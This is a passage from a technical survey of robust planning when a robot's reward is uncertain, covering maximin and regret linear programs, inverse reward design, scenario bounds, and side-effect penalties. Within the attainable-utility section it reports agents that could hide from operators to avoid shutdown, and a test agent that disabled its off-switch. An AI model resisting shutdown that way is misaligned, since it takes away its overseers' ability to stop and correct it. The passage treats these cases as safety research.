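maximise t subject to 8u_A + 2u_B ≥ t, −4u_A + 6u_B ≥ t, u_A + u_B = 1, and u_A, u_B ≥ 0

If the robot takes route A with probability p, its expected return is 2 + 6p under reward 1 and 6 − 10p under reward 2. Raising p increases the first and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/4. Both returns are then 3.5, which is 1.5 more than the robot can guarantee by always taking the same route.

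Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solution shows that the first can't be improved. Here the dual chooses non-negative weights λ_i that add up to 1, blends the samples into a single reward Σλ_i r_i, and looks for the blend under which even the best policy earns least:

minimise p₀·v subject to v(s) ≥ Σ_i λ_i r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s,a,s′) v(s′) for every s and a

Once the weights are fixed, the variables v(s) are the values of an ordinary planning problem, so the recursion that failed earlier is valid again. In the two-route case, a weight of 0.625 on reward 1 makes route A worth 0.625 × 8 − 0.375 × 4 = 3.5 and route B worth 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 6 = 3.5. No policy can guarantee more than 3.5, because no policy earns more than that under this blend and a policy's worst case can't exceed its return under a blend.

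The weights alone don't give the robot its policy. The two routes tie under the blended reward, so a planner given only that reward might return either one, with a guarantee of −4 or 2. The solution needs the coin because the improvement comes from mixing two routes that fail under different rewards. If m samples tie for worst, a solution at a corner of the feasible set uses at most m − 1 actions beyond one per visited state. Two samples tie in the example, so there is one extra action.

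The 0.625 isn't a belief about which reward is true. Posterior probabilities affect this kind of planning only by determining which rewards the sampler draws, and a reward has the same effect on the plan whether it is drawn once or a thousand times. If both rewards are equally likely, a robot that plans with the mean reward takes route B and averages 4. The worst-case plan averages 0.5 less but raises the guaranteed return from 2 to 3.5.

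The guarantee is also an average over the robot's random choice of route. If reward 2 is correct, a quarter of the robots that follow this policy take route A and get −4. A designer with a fleet of robots may be content with that, but one with a single robot and an outcome she can't undo might reasonably prefer route B, which guarantees 2.

Requiring fixed rather than randomised actions makes the computation harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) studied a model in which only a limited number of states can have parameters that differ from their expected values. An efficient algorithm was already known for finding the best randomised policy when only the rewards are uncertain. They showed that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only a single terminal reward may deviate, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The worst cases in that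 problem form a short list of reward functions, as posterior samples do, so a robot restricted to deterministic policies faces the same difficulty.

### Playing a game against the samples

The same problem can be treated as a game in which the robot picks a policy and an imaginary opponent picks the reward. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) took this approach for a robot that plans a path past sensors placed by an adversary. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gave an algorithm of this type with a bound on the number of planning solves. This paper, too, is mainly about learning from an expert, but a version of the algorithm that needs no expert maximises the worst-case return, as the linear program does.

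Their algorithm gives each of the N rewards an equal weight and then repeats three steps. It blends the rewards by their weights and solves the ordinary planning problem for the blend. It computes the return of the resulting policy under each reward separately. Then it multiplies the i-th weight by β raised to the power G_i, where G_i is the i-th return rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and

β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln N / T))

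for a run of T rounds. Since β is below 1, the weights shrink most for the rewards under which the policy did well, and the next blend leans towards the ones it neglected. At the end, the robot picks one of the T policies at random and follows it throughout.

In the two-route example, the algorithm starts with equal weights on the two rewards and picks B, which averages 4 against 2 for A. Route B returns 4 less under reward 1 than under reward 2, so the weight on reward 1 rises. When that weight passes 0.625, the algorithm switches to A. Route A returns 12 more under reward 1 than under reward 2, so one round of A reverses the weight change from three rounds of B. The algorithm therefore settles into taking A in about one round in four, which matches the linear program's solution.

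Syed and Schapire prove that the worst-case return is within ε of the best possible if

T ≥ 9 ln N / (2(ε′(1−γ))²)

where ε′ is ε/3 when the planning and the returns are exact, and smaller otherwise. The bound assumes rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.95, returns then lie between −20 and 20, and getting within 1 of the optimum with 2,000 samples takes about 123,000 planning solves. That is nearly twelve times the 10,500 solves that it took to draw the samples. Doubling the number of samples raises the figure only to 134,000, because N appears inside the logarithm, but halving the permitted error quadruples it. The algorithm suits a robot that has many samples and can accept a rough answer.

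The random choice among T policies is awkward to store and inspect. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one of the T policies must satisfy their guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true reward, which the robot doesn't know. In the two-route case, A exceeds 3.5 under reward 1 and B exceeds it under reward 2. A year later, Syed, Bowling and Schapire found a better solution by averaging the occupancy measures of all T policies and normalising. This gives a single policy with the same return as the mixture under every reward.

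They also timed the two approaches. The table gives the average number of seconds, over ten trials, that each method took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's under the true reward. One version of the game-playing algorithm solved its planning problems by value iteration, and the other used policy iteration.

| Grid | Rewards | Game, value iteration | Game, policy iteration | Linear program |
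|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 114 | 85 | 31 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 589 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 11 |

The linear program was faster on every grid, by a factor of 2.5 to 4 in the first three rows and by more than 100 in the last. Much of that last gap arose because the game-playing versions evaluated each policy separately under every reward, so their work grew with the number of rewards. A third version used a linear-programming solver in every round to find occupancy measures, then computed the returns as inner products. It was the slowest on most grids, but its time rose only from 792 to 1,128 seconds between the last two rows. A version that computed each policy's occupancies once, by solving S linear equations, would probably have avoided both the growth with the number of rewards and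 the third version's slowness.

Five years earlier, McMahan and colleagues had reported the opposite result. On their path-planning problem, game-playing algorithms ran at least ten times faster than solving the linear program directly. The two comparisons used different problems, solvers and game-playing algorithms. McMahan and colleagues' double oracle algorithm keeps short lists of policies and rewards, and solves the small game between them exactly. It then adds the best policy against the current mixture of rewards and the worst reward for the current mixture of policies, and repeats until neither improves on the current solution. On the two routes, it reaches exactly 3.5 after a few planning solves, whereas reweighting only approaches that value.

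Game-playing has a clearer advantage when nobody can list the states, because the linear program then can't be written down. A game-playing algorithm needs only a planner and a way to measure returns. *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (2022) uses the double oracle this way, with an off-the-shelf planner and a finite collection of cost functions. The number of solves matters a great deal here. At an hour of training each, the 123,000 solves in the earlier bound would take 14 years.

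Syed and colleagues also found that the game-playing method can produce better policies than the linear program, although both have the same theoretical guarantee. In a driving simulator with three known rewards (for speed, for avoiding collisions and for staying on the road), they gave both methods experts who were good at only one of the three. They then scored the learned policies under 10,000 random weightings of the rewards. The game-playing policies averaged 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74 for the three experts, and the linear program's averaged 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12. Syed and colleagues suggest that several policies beat the expert in these cases, and that the linear program chooses badly among them.

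A robot planning against posterior samples can have the same problem, because many policies may share the best worst-case return and the program's objective ignores how well they do under the other samples. A second linear program would fix this by holding t at its optimum and maximising the average return.

### Regret and value at risk

A single sample under which every policy does badly can determine the maximin plan, even if the robot's choice hardly matters under that sample. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each return with the best that any policy could achieve under the same sample, and minimising the largest shortfall. In the two-route example, the best achievable returns under the two samples are 8 and 6. Taking A with probability p leaves shortfalls of 6 − 6p and 10p, which are equal at p = 3/8. The robot then takes A more often than under maximin, and its return is at most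 3.75 below the best under either sample, but its worst-case return falls from 3.5 to 2.25.

With a list of samples, minimax-regret planning is only slightly harder than maximin planning. The reward rows become r_i·u ≥ V_i − δ, where V_i is the best return under sample i, and the program minimises δ. Computing each V_i takes one planning solve. If the robot will act in the environment where it saw the demonstrations, a sampler that plans for every candidate has already computed these values. A robot that has moved to a new map needs N further solves, which take about 12 billion operations for 2,000 samples on the hundred-cell grid.

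The computation becomes hard when the possible rewards are defined by constraints instead of a list. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that finding the minimax-regret strategy is NP-hard, and give algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. For a fixed policy, finding the reward with the lowest return means minimising a linear function, which is easy. Finding the reward with the largest regret means maximising a convex function, because the best achievable return is a maximum over policies. The maximum lies at a corner of the set of possible rewards, and separate bounds on the rewards of 50 state-action pairs give 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

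Regan and Boutilier therefore generate the corners as they need them. A linear program finds the best policy against the rewards found so far, and a second problem finds the reward under which that policy has the most regret. The second problem has a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair and takes nearly all the computing time, so exact solutions are feasible only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values made the second problem much faster to solve, with an average error well under 10%. Each computation with this shortcut took under 3 seconds on a problem with 90 states and 10 actions.

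They accepted the extra computation because it meant asking the user fewer questions. Their agent could ask whether the reward for a given state-action pair was above some value. In the 90-state problem, an agent guided by regret asked about only 12% of the 900 pairs, compared with 68% for one guided by maximin planning, and its regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions. An agent can also speed up the regret computation by storing the policies that no other policy beats under every possible reward, but there are generally so many of these that much of the advantage is lost. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier approximate this set and improve the approximation by adding and removing policies while the agent is still asking questions.

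Value at risk is harder to optimise than the worst case, even over a finite list of reward samples. At the 95% level, it is the highest return that the policy reaches under at least 95% of the samples, so the robot may ignore the worst 5%. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) found that some criteria of this type can be optimised efficiently and others are intractable. Brown and colleagues describe optimising value at risk under an uncertain reward as NP-hard. The solver has to choose which samples to ignore, and each choice gives a different linear program. With 2,000 samples and 100 to leave out, there are about 10¹⁷¹ choices.

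Mixing policies can also make value at risk worse, which can't happen with maximin planning. Suppose there are 20 equally likely samples. One policy returns −10 under the first sample and 5 under the rest, and another returns −10 under the second sample and 5 under the rest. Each reaches 5 under 95% of the samples. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected return of −2.5 under each of the first two samples, so the mixture reaches 5 under only 90%, and its value at risk falls to −2.5. No linear program of the kind above can represent such an objective. Conditional value at risk averages the returns under the worst samples instead of ignoring them, which makes the problem a linear program again.

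## How inverse reward design planned against its samples, 2017

Once Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had sampled reward weights for Lavaland, they still had to decide how the robot would plan with them. The appendix to their paper gives two planners. One is maximin planning over whole trajectories. The other takes the worst sampled weight vector w_i separately at every state s_t on the trajectory ξ:

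whole-trajectory minimum: max over ξ of [ min over i of w_i·φ(ξ) ]

per-step minimum: max over ξ of [ Σ_t min over i of w_i·φ(s_t) ]

Here φ(s_t) is the feature vector of one state and φ(ξ) is the sum of these vectors along the trajectory. The whole-trajectory minimum requires the linear program from the previous section. The per-step minimum is the shortcut that made every corridor and turn worth 0 in the junction example, but it did better in the paper's tests and takes much less computation.

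### One ordinary planning solve

To use the per-step minimum, the robot scores each cell under all N samples, keeps the lowest score as that cell's reward, and runs value iteration once. With 100 cells, 50 features and 2,000 samples, the scoring takes 10 million multiplications, less computation than two runs of value iteration. If every cell of a given terrain has the same features, the robot only has to score each terrain rather than each cell.

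The result is an ordinary MDP, so any existing planner can solve it. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, on 12-by-12 grids with 10 or 100 sampled rewards.

The disadvantage is excessive caution. In the two-route example, route A returned 8 under reward 1 and −4 under reward 2, and route B returned 2 and 6. Suppose each route crosses two cells, with these rewards:

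| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, first cell | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Route A, second cell | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Route B, first cell | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Route B, second cell | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The per-step minima add up to −4 for route A and −1 for route B, so the robot stays where it is if it can do so for a reward of 0. But route B guarantees 2, and taking route A a quarter of the time and route B otherwise guarantees an expected 3.5. Route B's total of −1 combines the first cell's value under reward 1 with the second cell's value under reward 2, and neither sampled reward gives both values.

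Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that, in general, this kind of recursion finds the exact worst case over a larger set of rewards. That set contains every reward function that takes each state's value from any of the samples. With 2,000 samples and 100 cells, there can be about 10³³⁰ such functions. One planning solve protects the robot against all of them, including any that the evidence rules out.

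The extra caution grows with the length of the route. Suppose a route crosses ten unfamiliar cells, and the posterior for each cell's reward is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over 100 samples, the worst total for the route averages about −8. The ten per-step minima add up to about −25, because a high reward in one cell no longer offsets a low reward in another.

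On Liampas's grids, a robot that planned with the per-step minimum over 100 samples tended to stay near its starting cell. He calls the general problem "blindness to success", meaning that the agent stays in states it rates as safe instead of pursuing its goal. Subtracting the variance of each cell's sampled rewards from their mean worked better than the per-step minimum with either 10 or 100 samples, and like the minimum, it takes one planning solve. However, a variance coefficient of 100 instead of 1 also kept the robot close to the start. The project was small, and a program stood in for the human.

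### Choosing a zero point

With either minimum, adding the same vector to the features of every state can also change which sample is worst. The addition changes the return of all trajectories of a given length by the same amount under any one sample, but that amount differs between samples. Planning with the mean reward avoids this problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a choice between two actions to show how shifting the features can change the robot's decision. Shifting them so that the second action's features are all zero makes its reward 0 under every sample. The first action then has a better worst case only if its reward is positive under every sample, so one sample that gives it a negative reward is enough to make the robot choose the second action. Shifting the features so that the first action's are all zero would favour the first action in the same way.

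The two routes show how much this choice matters. The table lists each route's return after subtracting a reference return under each reward, followed by the resulting whole-trajectory maximin plan. Each pair gives the values under rewards 1 and 2.

| Reference return | Route A | Route B | Maximin plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 8, −4 | 2, 6 | A with probability 1/4 |
| Route B's return: 2, 6 | 6, −10 | 0, 0 | always B |
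| Route A's return: 8, −4 | 0, 0 | −6, 10 | always A |
| Best available: 8, 6 | 0, −10 | −6, 0 | A with probability 3/8 |

The last row is minimax regret from the previous section. If the two rewards are equally likely, route B beats route A by 2 on average in every row, so a robot that plans with the mean reward always takes route B.

More evidence of the same kind can't fix the zero point, because the exact posterior doesn't change when the features shift. Human preferences between trajectories can't fix it either, because they constrain the difference in reward between two trajectories but not the reward of either one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) plans for the worst reward consistent with such preferences. To handle the missing zero point, its algorithm subtracts the value of a reference distribution before comparing policies.

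Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references, and the amount of computation they require differs greatly.

The robot subtracts the starting cell's features from those of every cell, which takes 5,000 subtractions on the hundred-cell grid with 50 features. Staying in the starting cell then earns a reward of 0 under every sample, so a robot that is very unsure about everything else tries to stay there.

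The zero point is the training feature counts, meaning the average feature vector of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produced in training. The robot computed these counts when it inferred the posterior, so it doesn't need to plan again to get them. When in doubt, it tries to reproduce the mix of features it encountered in training.

*The log normalising constant.* For each sample, the robot subtracts

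c_i = log ∫ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)) dξ

which makes w_i·φ(ξ) − c_i the log-probability of the trajectory under a maximum-entropy model with weights w_i. A trajectory then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every sample. In the two-route example, c_i is 8.002 under reward 1 and 6.00005 under reward 2, so the plan is almost the minimax-regret plan. A larger map has many more trajectories, and c_i also depends on how many of them are good.

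Computing c_i takes one soft-planning pass per sample, and each pass takes as many updates as an ordinary planning solve over the same number of steps. With 2,000 samples, planning against the per-step minimum therefore takes the equivalent of 2,001 solves instead of one. The robot has to repeat the passes on each new map because the integral covers the trajectories available on that map.

### Which planner did better

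Before their main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared every combination of the two minima and the three references on the two simpler versions of Lavaland. The choice of minimum made the biggest difference, and they found the per-step minimum "substantially more robust". Among the references, the training feature counts did best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since even with lava present the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expect the best reference to vary by situation.

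*Inverse Reward Design* made the comparison to choose a planner for its main experiment, so the Lavaland results probably didn't require a linear program. It chose the planner using the same two simpler versions that appear in the main results, which may make those results look somewhat better than they should. It didn't use the harder versions, which have 50 numbers per cell, to make the choice.

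The main experiment also measured only how often the robot entered lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score. If the preliminary comparison used the same measure, it would favour the more cautious planner without showing how much caution reduced its performance on the task.

Gadot and colleagues found the opposite in a small problem with known transitions. They trained one policy against an uncertainty set that limits the reward error separately in each state, and another against a set that limits the total error across all states. They then tested both policies on 1,000 sampled rewards whose errors were correlated between states. The policy trained with the limit on total error had the better average over its worst 5% of draws, and its performance depended less on guessing the right limit.

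Their uncertainty sets were continuous regions around a known reward, so there was no risk of leaving out the worst case by failing to sample it. That risk existed in Lavaland, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is why the per-step minimum did better there.

### Combinations that no sample contains

The explanation in "Inverse Reward Design" is that the per-step minimum can rely on a different sample to capture the worst case for each type of cell, while the whole-trajectory minimum needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every type at once.

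If a set of rewards has posterior probability p, then N independent samples all miss it with probability (1−p)ᴺ. A 95% chance of drawing at least one reward from the set takes about 300 samples when p = 1%, as in the earlier case, and 2,995 when p = 0.1%.

Now suppose the map has three unfamiliar terrains, and each is bad in 10% of the samples, independently of the others. All three are bad together in 0.1% of samples, so the robot needs 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of one that condemns all three. A 95% chance of at least one sample against each terrain requires

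(1 − 0.9ᴺ)³ ≥ 0.95

which holds from N = 39. With ten such terrains, the per-step minimum needs 51 samples and the whole-trajectory minimum about 30 billion.

These numbers support the explanation but make the problem look worse than it is, because the robot can avoid all three terrains even if no single sample gives all three a low reward. A route that crosses only one of them scores badly under a sample that gives that terrain a low reward, unless the same sample gives high enough rewards elsewhere on the route to compensate. Suppose the robot can stay put for a reward of 0 or cross one lava cell to reach the target. One sample values lava at −10 and the target at 12, and another values them at 0 and 1. The route totals 2 under the first sample and 1 under the second, so the whole-trajectory planner sends the robot across the lava. The per-step minima are −10 and 1, which add up to −9,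 so the per-step planner has the robot stay put.

The per-step planner in effect adds a missing sample, with lava at −10 and the target at 1. Whether this is justified depends on the posterior. Alice's training map gave no evidence about lava, so if the prior treats the weights as independent, any lava weight can occur with any plausible target weight, and the robot should guard against this combination. If the evidence links the two weights, the combination may be impossible, in which case the caution is unnecessary.

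Using fewer samples can save more computation than avoiding the linear program. The earlier chain, which discards 500 steps and then keeps every fifth, takes 695 solves to produce 39 samples and 15,475 to produce 2,995.

Extra samples also make the robot more cautious. If the posterior for a lava cell's reward is a normal distribution, the lowest of 10 samples averages 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 100 averages 2.5, and the lowest of 10,000 averages 3.9. Because this posterior is unbounded, the average worst case keeps falling as the number of samples grows, so a designer who chooses that number is partly choosing how cautious the robot will be.

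### Bounds from scenario optimisation

The formula (1−p)ᴺ applies to a set of rewards chosen before sampling. But a planner chooses its policy after seeing the samples, and it is likely to choose one whose worst rewards are missing from them. Engineers face the same problem when they design a controller or a structure against randomly sampled conditions, and research on scenario optimisation has produced bounds for it.

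In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2004) study convex problems with N randomly drawn constraints. These include the robust linear program, in which each sampled reward adds the constraint that the policy's return must be at least t. The violation probability is the posterior probability of a reward under which the return falls below t. Calafiore and Campi prove that this probability is at most n/(N+1) on average over random draws of the samples, where n is the number of variables.

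In the proof, we draw N + 1 rewards, set one aside and plan with the other N. The plan can violate the omitted reward's constraint only if adding that constraint would change the solution. A convex program with n variables has at most n constraints whose removal changes the solution, so at most n of the N + 1 choices of omitted reward lead to a violation. All the rewards come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the one omitted.

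The program for the hundred-cell grid has 401 variables, but its 100 flow equations leave only 301 free. If the reward is linear in 50 features, the sampled constraints involve only the 50 feature counts and t, so n is 51 for a grid of any size. With 2,000 samples, the average violation probability is then at most 2.5%.

A similar argument works for the per-step minimum. After N samples, one more sets a new low for a given terrain with probability at most 1/(N+1). The probability that it sets a new low for at least one of m terrains is at most m/(N+1), which is 7.5% for three terrains and 39 samples. If it sets no new low, the policy's return under that sample is at least the value the planner computed.

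An average bound still allows an unlucky draw of samples. To keep the violation probability below ε with confidence 1 − β, Calafiore and Campi's result requires N ≥ n/(εβ) − 1. Their example has two variables with ε and β both at 1%, and needs 19,999 constraints, which an ordinary PC handled easily. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later proved a much tighter bound:

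P(violation > ε) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C(N,i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

Here C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With one variable, the sum reduces to (1−ε)ᴺ, the formula for a set chosen in advance. The bound is exact when the number of constraints that matter always equals the number of variables, so no tighter bound can hold for all convex problems.

For the program with 51 variables, keeping violations below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 6,300 samples, compared with 101,999 under the older formula. Raising the confidence to 99.999% raises the total to only about 8,700, because the sum shrinks exponentially as N grows. Checking a fixed policy takes fewer samples than choosing one. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (2019) uses such bounds to find a threshold that sampled models satisfy, and its confidence level doesn't depend on the number of states.

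The bounds hold whatever posterior the sampler draws from, but they apply only to that posterior. They limit how often the return falls below t, but not how far. In an extreme example from Calafiore and Campi, the minimized objective is a million if the solution must guard against every possibility, and zero if it may ignore a set of probability one in a million. A designer who fears a rare disaster may care about the same rewards that the bounds allow the robot to ignore.

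Both results also require independent samples, which Markov chain Monte Carlo does not provide. If 2,000 correlated samples are equivalent to only 200 independent ones, the chance of missing a 1% region rises from about 2 in a billion to 13%. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends an earlier kind of scenario bound to cover dependent samples. The sequence must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, so the extension doesn't apply to a chain still moving away from its starting point.

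Calafiore and Campi suggest checking a finished solution against a new batch of independent samples, which can be large because the check involves no optimisation. Estimating the violation probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes 18,445 samples. If the reward is linear in the features, scoring the policy under each sample takes a single inner product. But the chain above would need about 92,000 more planning solves to draw that many samples, and those samples would still be correlated.

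## Fixed side-effect penalties and what they cost, 2018–2021

Robust planning starts from a set of plausible reward functions, and the researchers who developed side-effect penalties doubted that designers could supply one. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) do not assume "a reasonable feasible set of reward functions" and rely instead on the designer's chance to correct her mistakes. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, she can rewrite its reward and try again, but the new reward won't repair any expensive equipment the robot broke on the way. Such damage usually interferes with many goals, as spilt paint does with every goal that needs a clean floor. A robot that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it yet.

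Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, also point out that inverse reward design assumes the proxy is right for the training environment, so it can't prevent side effects that the proxy already causes there. If Alice's training map had a vase on the shortest path and her proxy sent the robot through it, the inference would treat the broken vase as part of behaviour she was happy with.

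Both groups plan once with the penalised reward r(s,a) − λd(s,a). Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions, because a ban would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty is small enough that the robot still makes the omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

### A penalty on known features

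The designer can set d by hand. Suppose the robot can reach its target in 4 steps across 2 unknown cells or in 10 steps on dirt. If she subtracts λ for each cell whose terrain was missing from the training map, the crossing returns −4 − 2λ and the detour returns −10. The robot takes the detour whenever λ is above 3, as it did under maximin planning.

This adds one lookup and one subtraction per step. On the hundred-cell grid, the designer changes 400 rewards before planning, which takes about 6 million operations, so the overhead is around 0.01%.

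However, she has to think of penalising unfamiliar terrain, and she gets no protection against effects she didn't foresee. The more general penalties avoid this by computing d from how the environment works, which accounts for most of the computation they require.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure a side effect by the states it puts out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

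R(x;y) = max over π of E[γ_rᴺ]

where N is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor. At γ_r = 1, this is the best achievable probability of ever getting to y. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would have been without the agent's action:

d(s;s′) = (1/S) Σ_y max( R(s′;y) − R(s;y), 0 )

One of their examples has two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four states. Breaking one vase makes the two states in which it is intact unreachable, so at γ_r = 1 the penalty is 1/2. Breaking both makes three states unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is 1 in both cases, so an agent that had to break one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

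For a fixed target y, R(x;y) is the value function of an ordinary planning problem with a reward of 1 for reaching y. The table has S² entries, and filling it takes S planning solves, one for each target. On the hundred-cell grid, that is 10,000 entries and 100 solves, which is easily manageable.

The number of states rises quickly once the grid contains anything the robot can move. One box gives 100 × 99 = 9,900 states and 98 million entries. Two identical boxes give 485,100 states and about 235 billion entries, or 1.9 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Even one box requires 9,900 planning solves, close to the 10,500 in the Markov chain that drew 2,000 posterior samples.

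Shortest-path searches can replace the planning solves if the environment is deterministic. Krakovna and colleagues' agent builds its table this way as it explores. After each move from s to s₂, it updates R(x;y) for every x that can reach s and every y that s₂ can reach, and these pairs may make up most of the table. The researchers acknowledge that the exact measure isn't tractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using a set of representative states. The agent can keep the table when the designer changes her reward or λ, because reachability depends only on the transitions.

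### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues replace the S target states with a short list of auxiliary reward functions. For the i-th one, Q_i(s,a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally for that reward. The penalty in attainable utility preservation, or AUP, compares each action with ∅, the action of doing nothing:

d(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s,∅)

The absolute value penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that would be shut down if it did nothing could keep its abilities by hiding from its operators, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

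The denominator makes λ easier to interpret. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The penalty d is then 1, which reduces a goal reward of 1 to 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes its task if λ is above 1.

Each auxiliary reward takes one planning solve. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards by default, for a total of 31 solves including the task itself, and found that 5 auxiliary rewards were enough in a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner. They generated each auxiliary reward by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. These are also sampled reward functions, but the agent doesn't check them against evidence, so it needs no solves for burn-in or rejected proposals.

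The auxiliary problems need a long horizon. A discount factor of 0.996 worked best in the crate test because lower values made ordinary movement look like a large side effect. With this discount factor, value iteration takes about 2,530 sweeps per solve by the bound in the first section, compared with 153 at 0.95. The 31 solves take about 3.1 billion operations on the hundred-cell grid. A posterior sampler with the same discount factor would slow down just as much.

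An agent that learns by trial and error can update all 31 Q-functions from the same experience, but it needs varied experience to learn about random goals. Turner and colleagues' agent moved entirely at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes. The penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) also uses several Q-functions to compare an action with doing nothing, but it averages only the losses.

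### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar quantity from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place. They reward the agent for remaining able to do it. Each possible later task is to reach one particular state, all states are equally likely, and the value of task i from state s is E[γ^N_i(s)], where N_i(s) is the number of steps to its goal. These values form the same reachability table as before, with S² entries.

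By itself, this reward would encourage the agent to take food away from a person, since eating it makes some later tasks impossible. The agent therefore gets credit for a task only when a hypothetical second agent, starting from the baseline state, has also reached the goal:

V_i(s,s′) = E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))]

In a deterministic environment, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

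Krakovna and colleagues estimated the reward from a sample of 10 tasks, but the exact method still ran out of memory on their largest test, a version of the puzzle game Sokoban with three boxes and three coins. They replaced the exact method's table with a small neural network that estimates the value from a state and a goal. At 0.2 seconds per episode, the network's 100,000 training episodes would take about 5.6 hours.

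The network version also prevented fewer side effects than the exact method. In the two-box puzzle, it averaged 0.53 side effects per episode, compared with none for the exact method and 2 for an agent without the extra reward. In the three-box puzzle, it averaged 1.04, compared with 3 for the agent without the extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more computation and energy than hand-designed penalties.

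The following counts include the planning solve for the task itself.

| Penalty | Solves with 100 states (robot only) | Solves with 9,900 states (robot and one box) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, on known features | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable utility, 5 auxiliary rewards | 6 | 6 |
| Attainable utility, 30 auxiliary rewards | 31 | 31 |
| Relative reachability, exact | 101 | 9,901 |
| Future tasks, all goal states | 101 | 9,901 |

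### Simulating inaction

The counts don't include the computation needed to find the baseline. Using the starting state takes the least computation because the agent only has to remember it, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a sushi restaurant environment, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility agents took the dish off the belt.

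The agent can instead compare its state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing since the start. This requires a simulator that runs one step for each real step. It also complicates planning, because the penalty for being in a given cell depends on the time step. For a 20-step deterministic task on the hundred-cell grid, the agent has to distinguish 2,000 combinations of cell and step. If the environment is random, the agent may have to track pairs of actual and baseline states.

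This baseline can also lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the simulation where the agent does nothing, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

Turner and colleagues solved this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty then depends only on the current state and action, so the planning problem is ordinary again. However, an agent that puts a vase on the belt has done no visible damage one step later, so they simulated further inaction after both the action and the inaction. Their planning agents looked up to nine steps ahead, which takes up to 18 simulated moves per comparison. At 18 moves per comparison, a training run of 5 million steps would need another 90 million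 simulated moves.

In a deterministic environment, the agent can avoid repeating these simulations by storing a discounted sum of values along the path of inaction from each state:

RV(s) = (1−γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s))

where I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues print the factor 1 − γ in front of both terms, which doesn't match their definition of RV.

Leaving out the simulation saves computation but can hide important effects. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent that compared only single steps disabled its off-switch. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains on, disabling the switch now gives 1/(1−γ) and waiting one step first gives γ/(1−γ), a difference of only 1. The difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996.

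### A test in SafeLife

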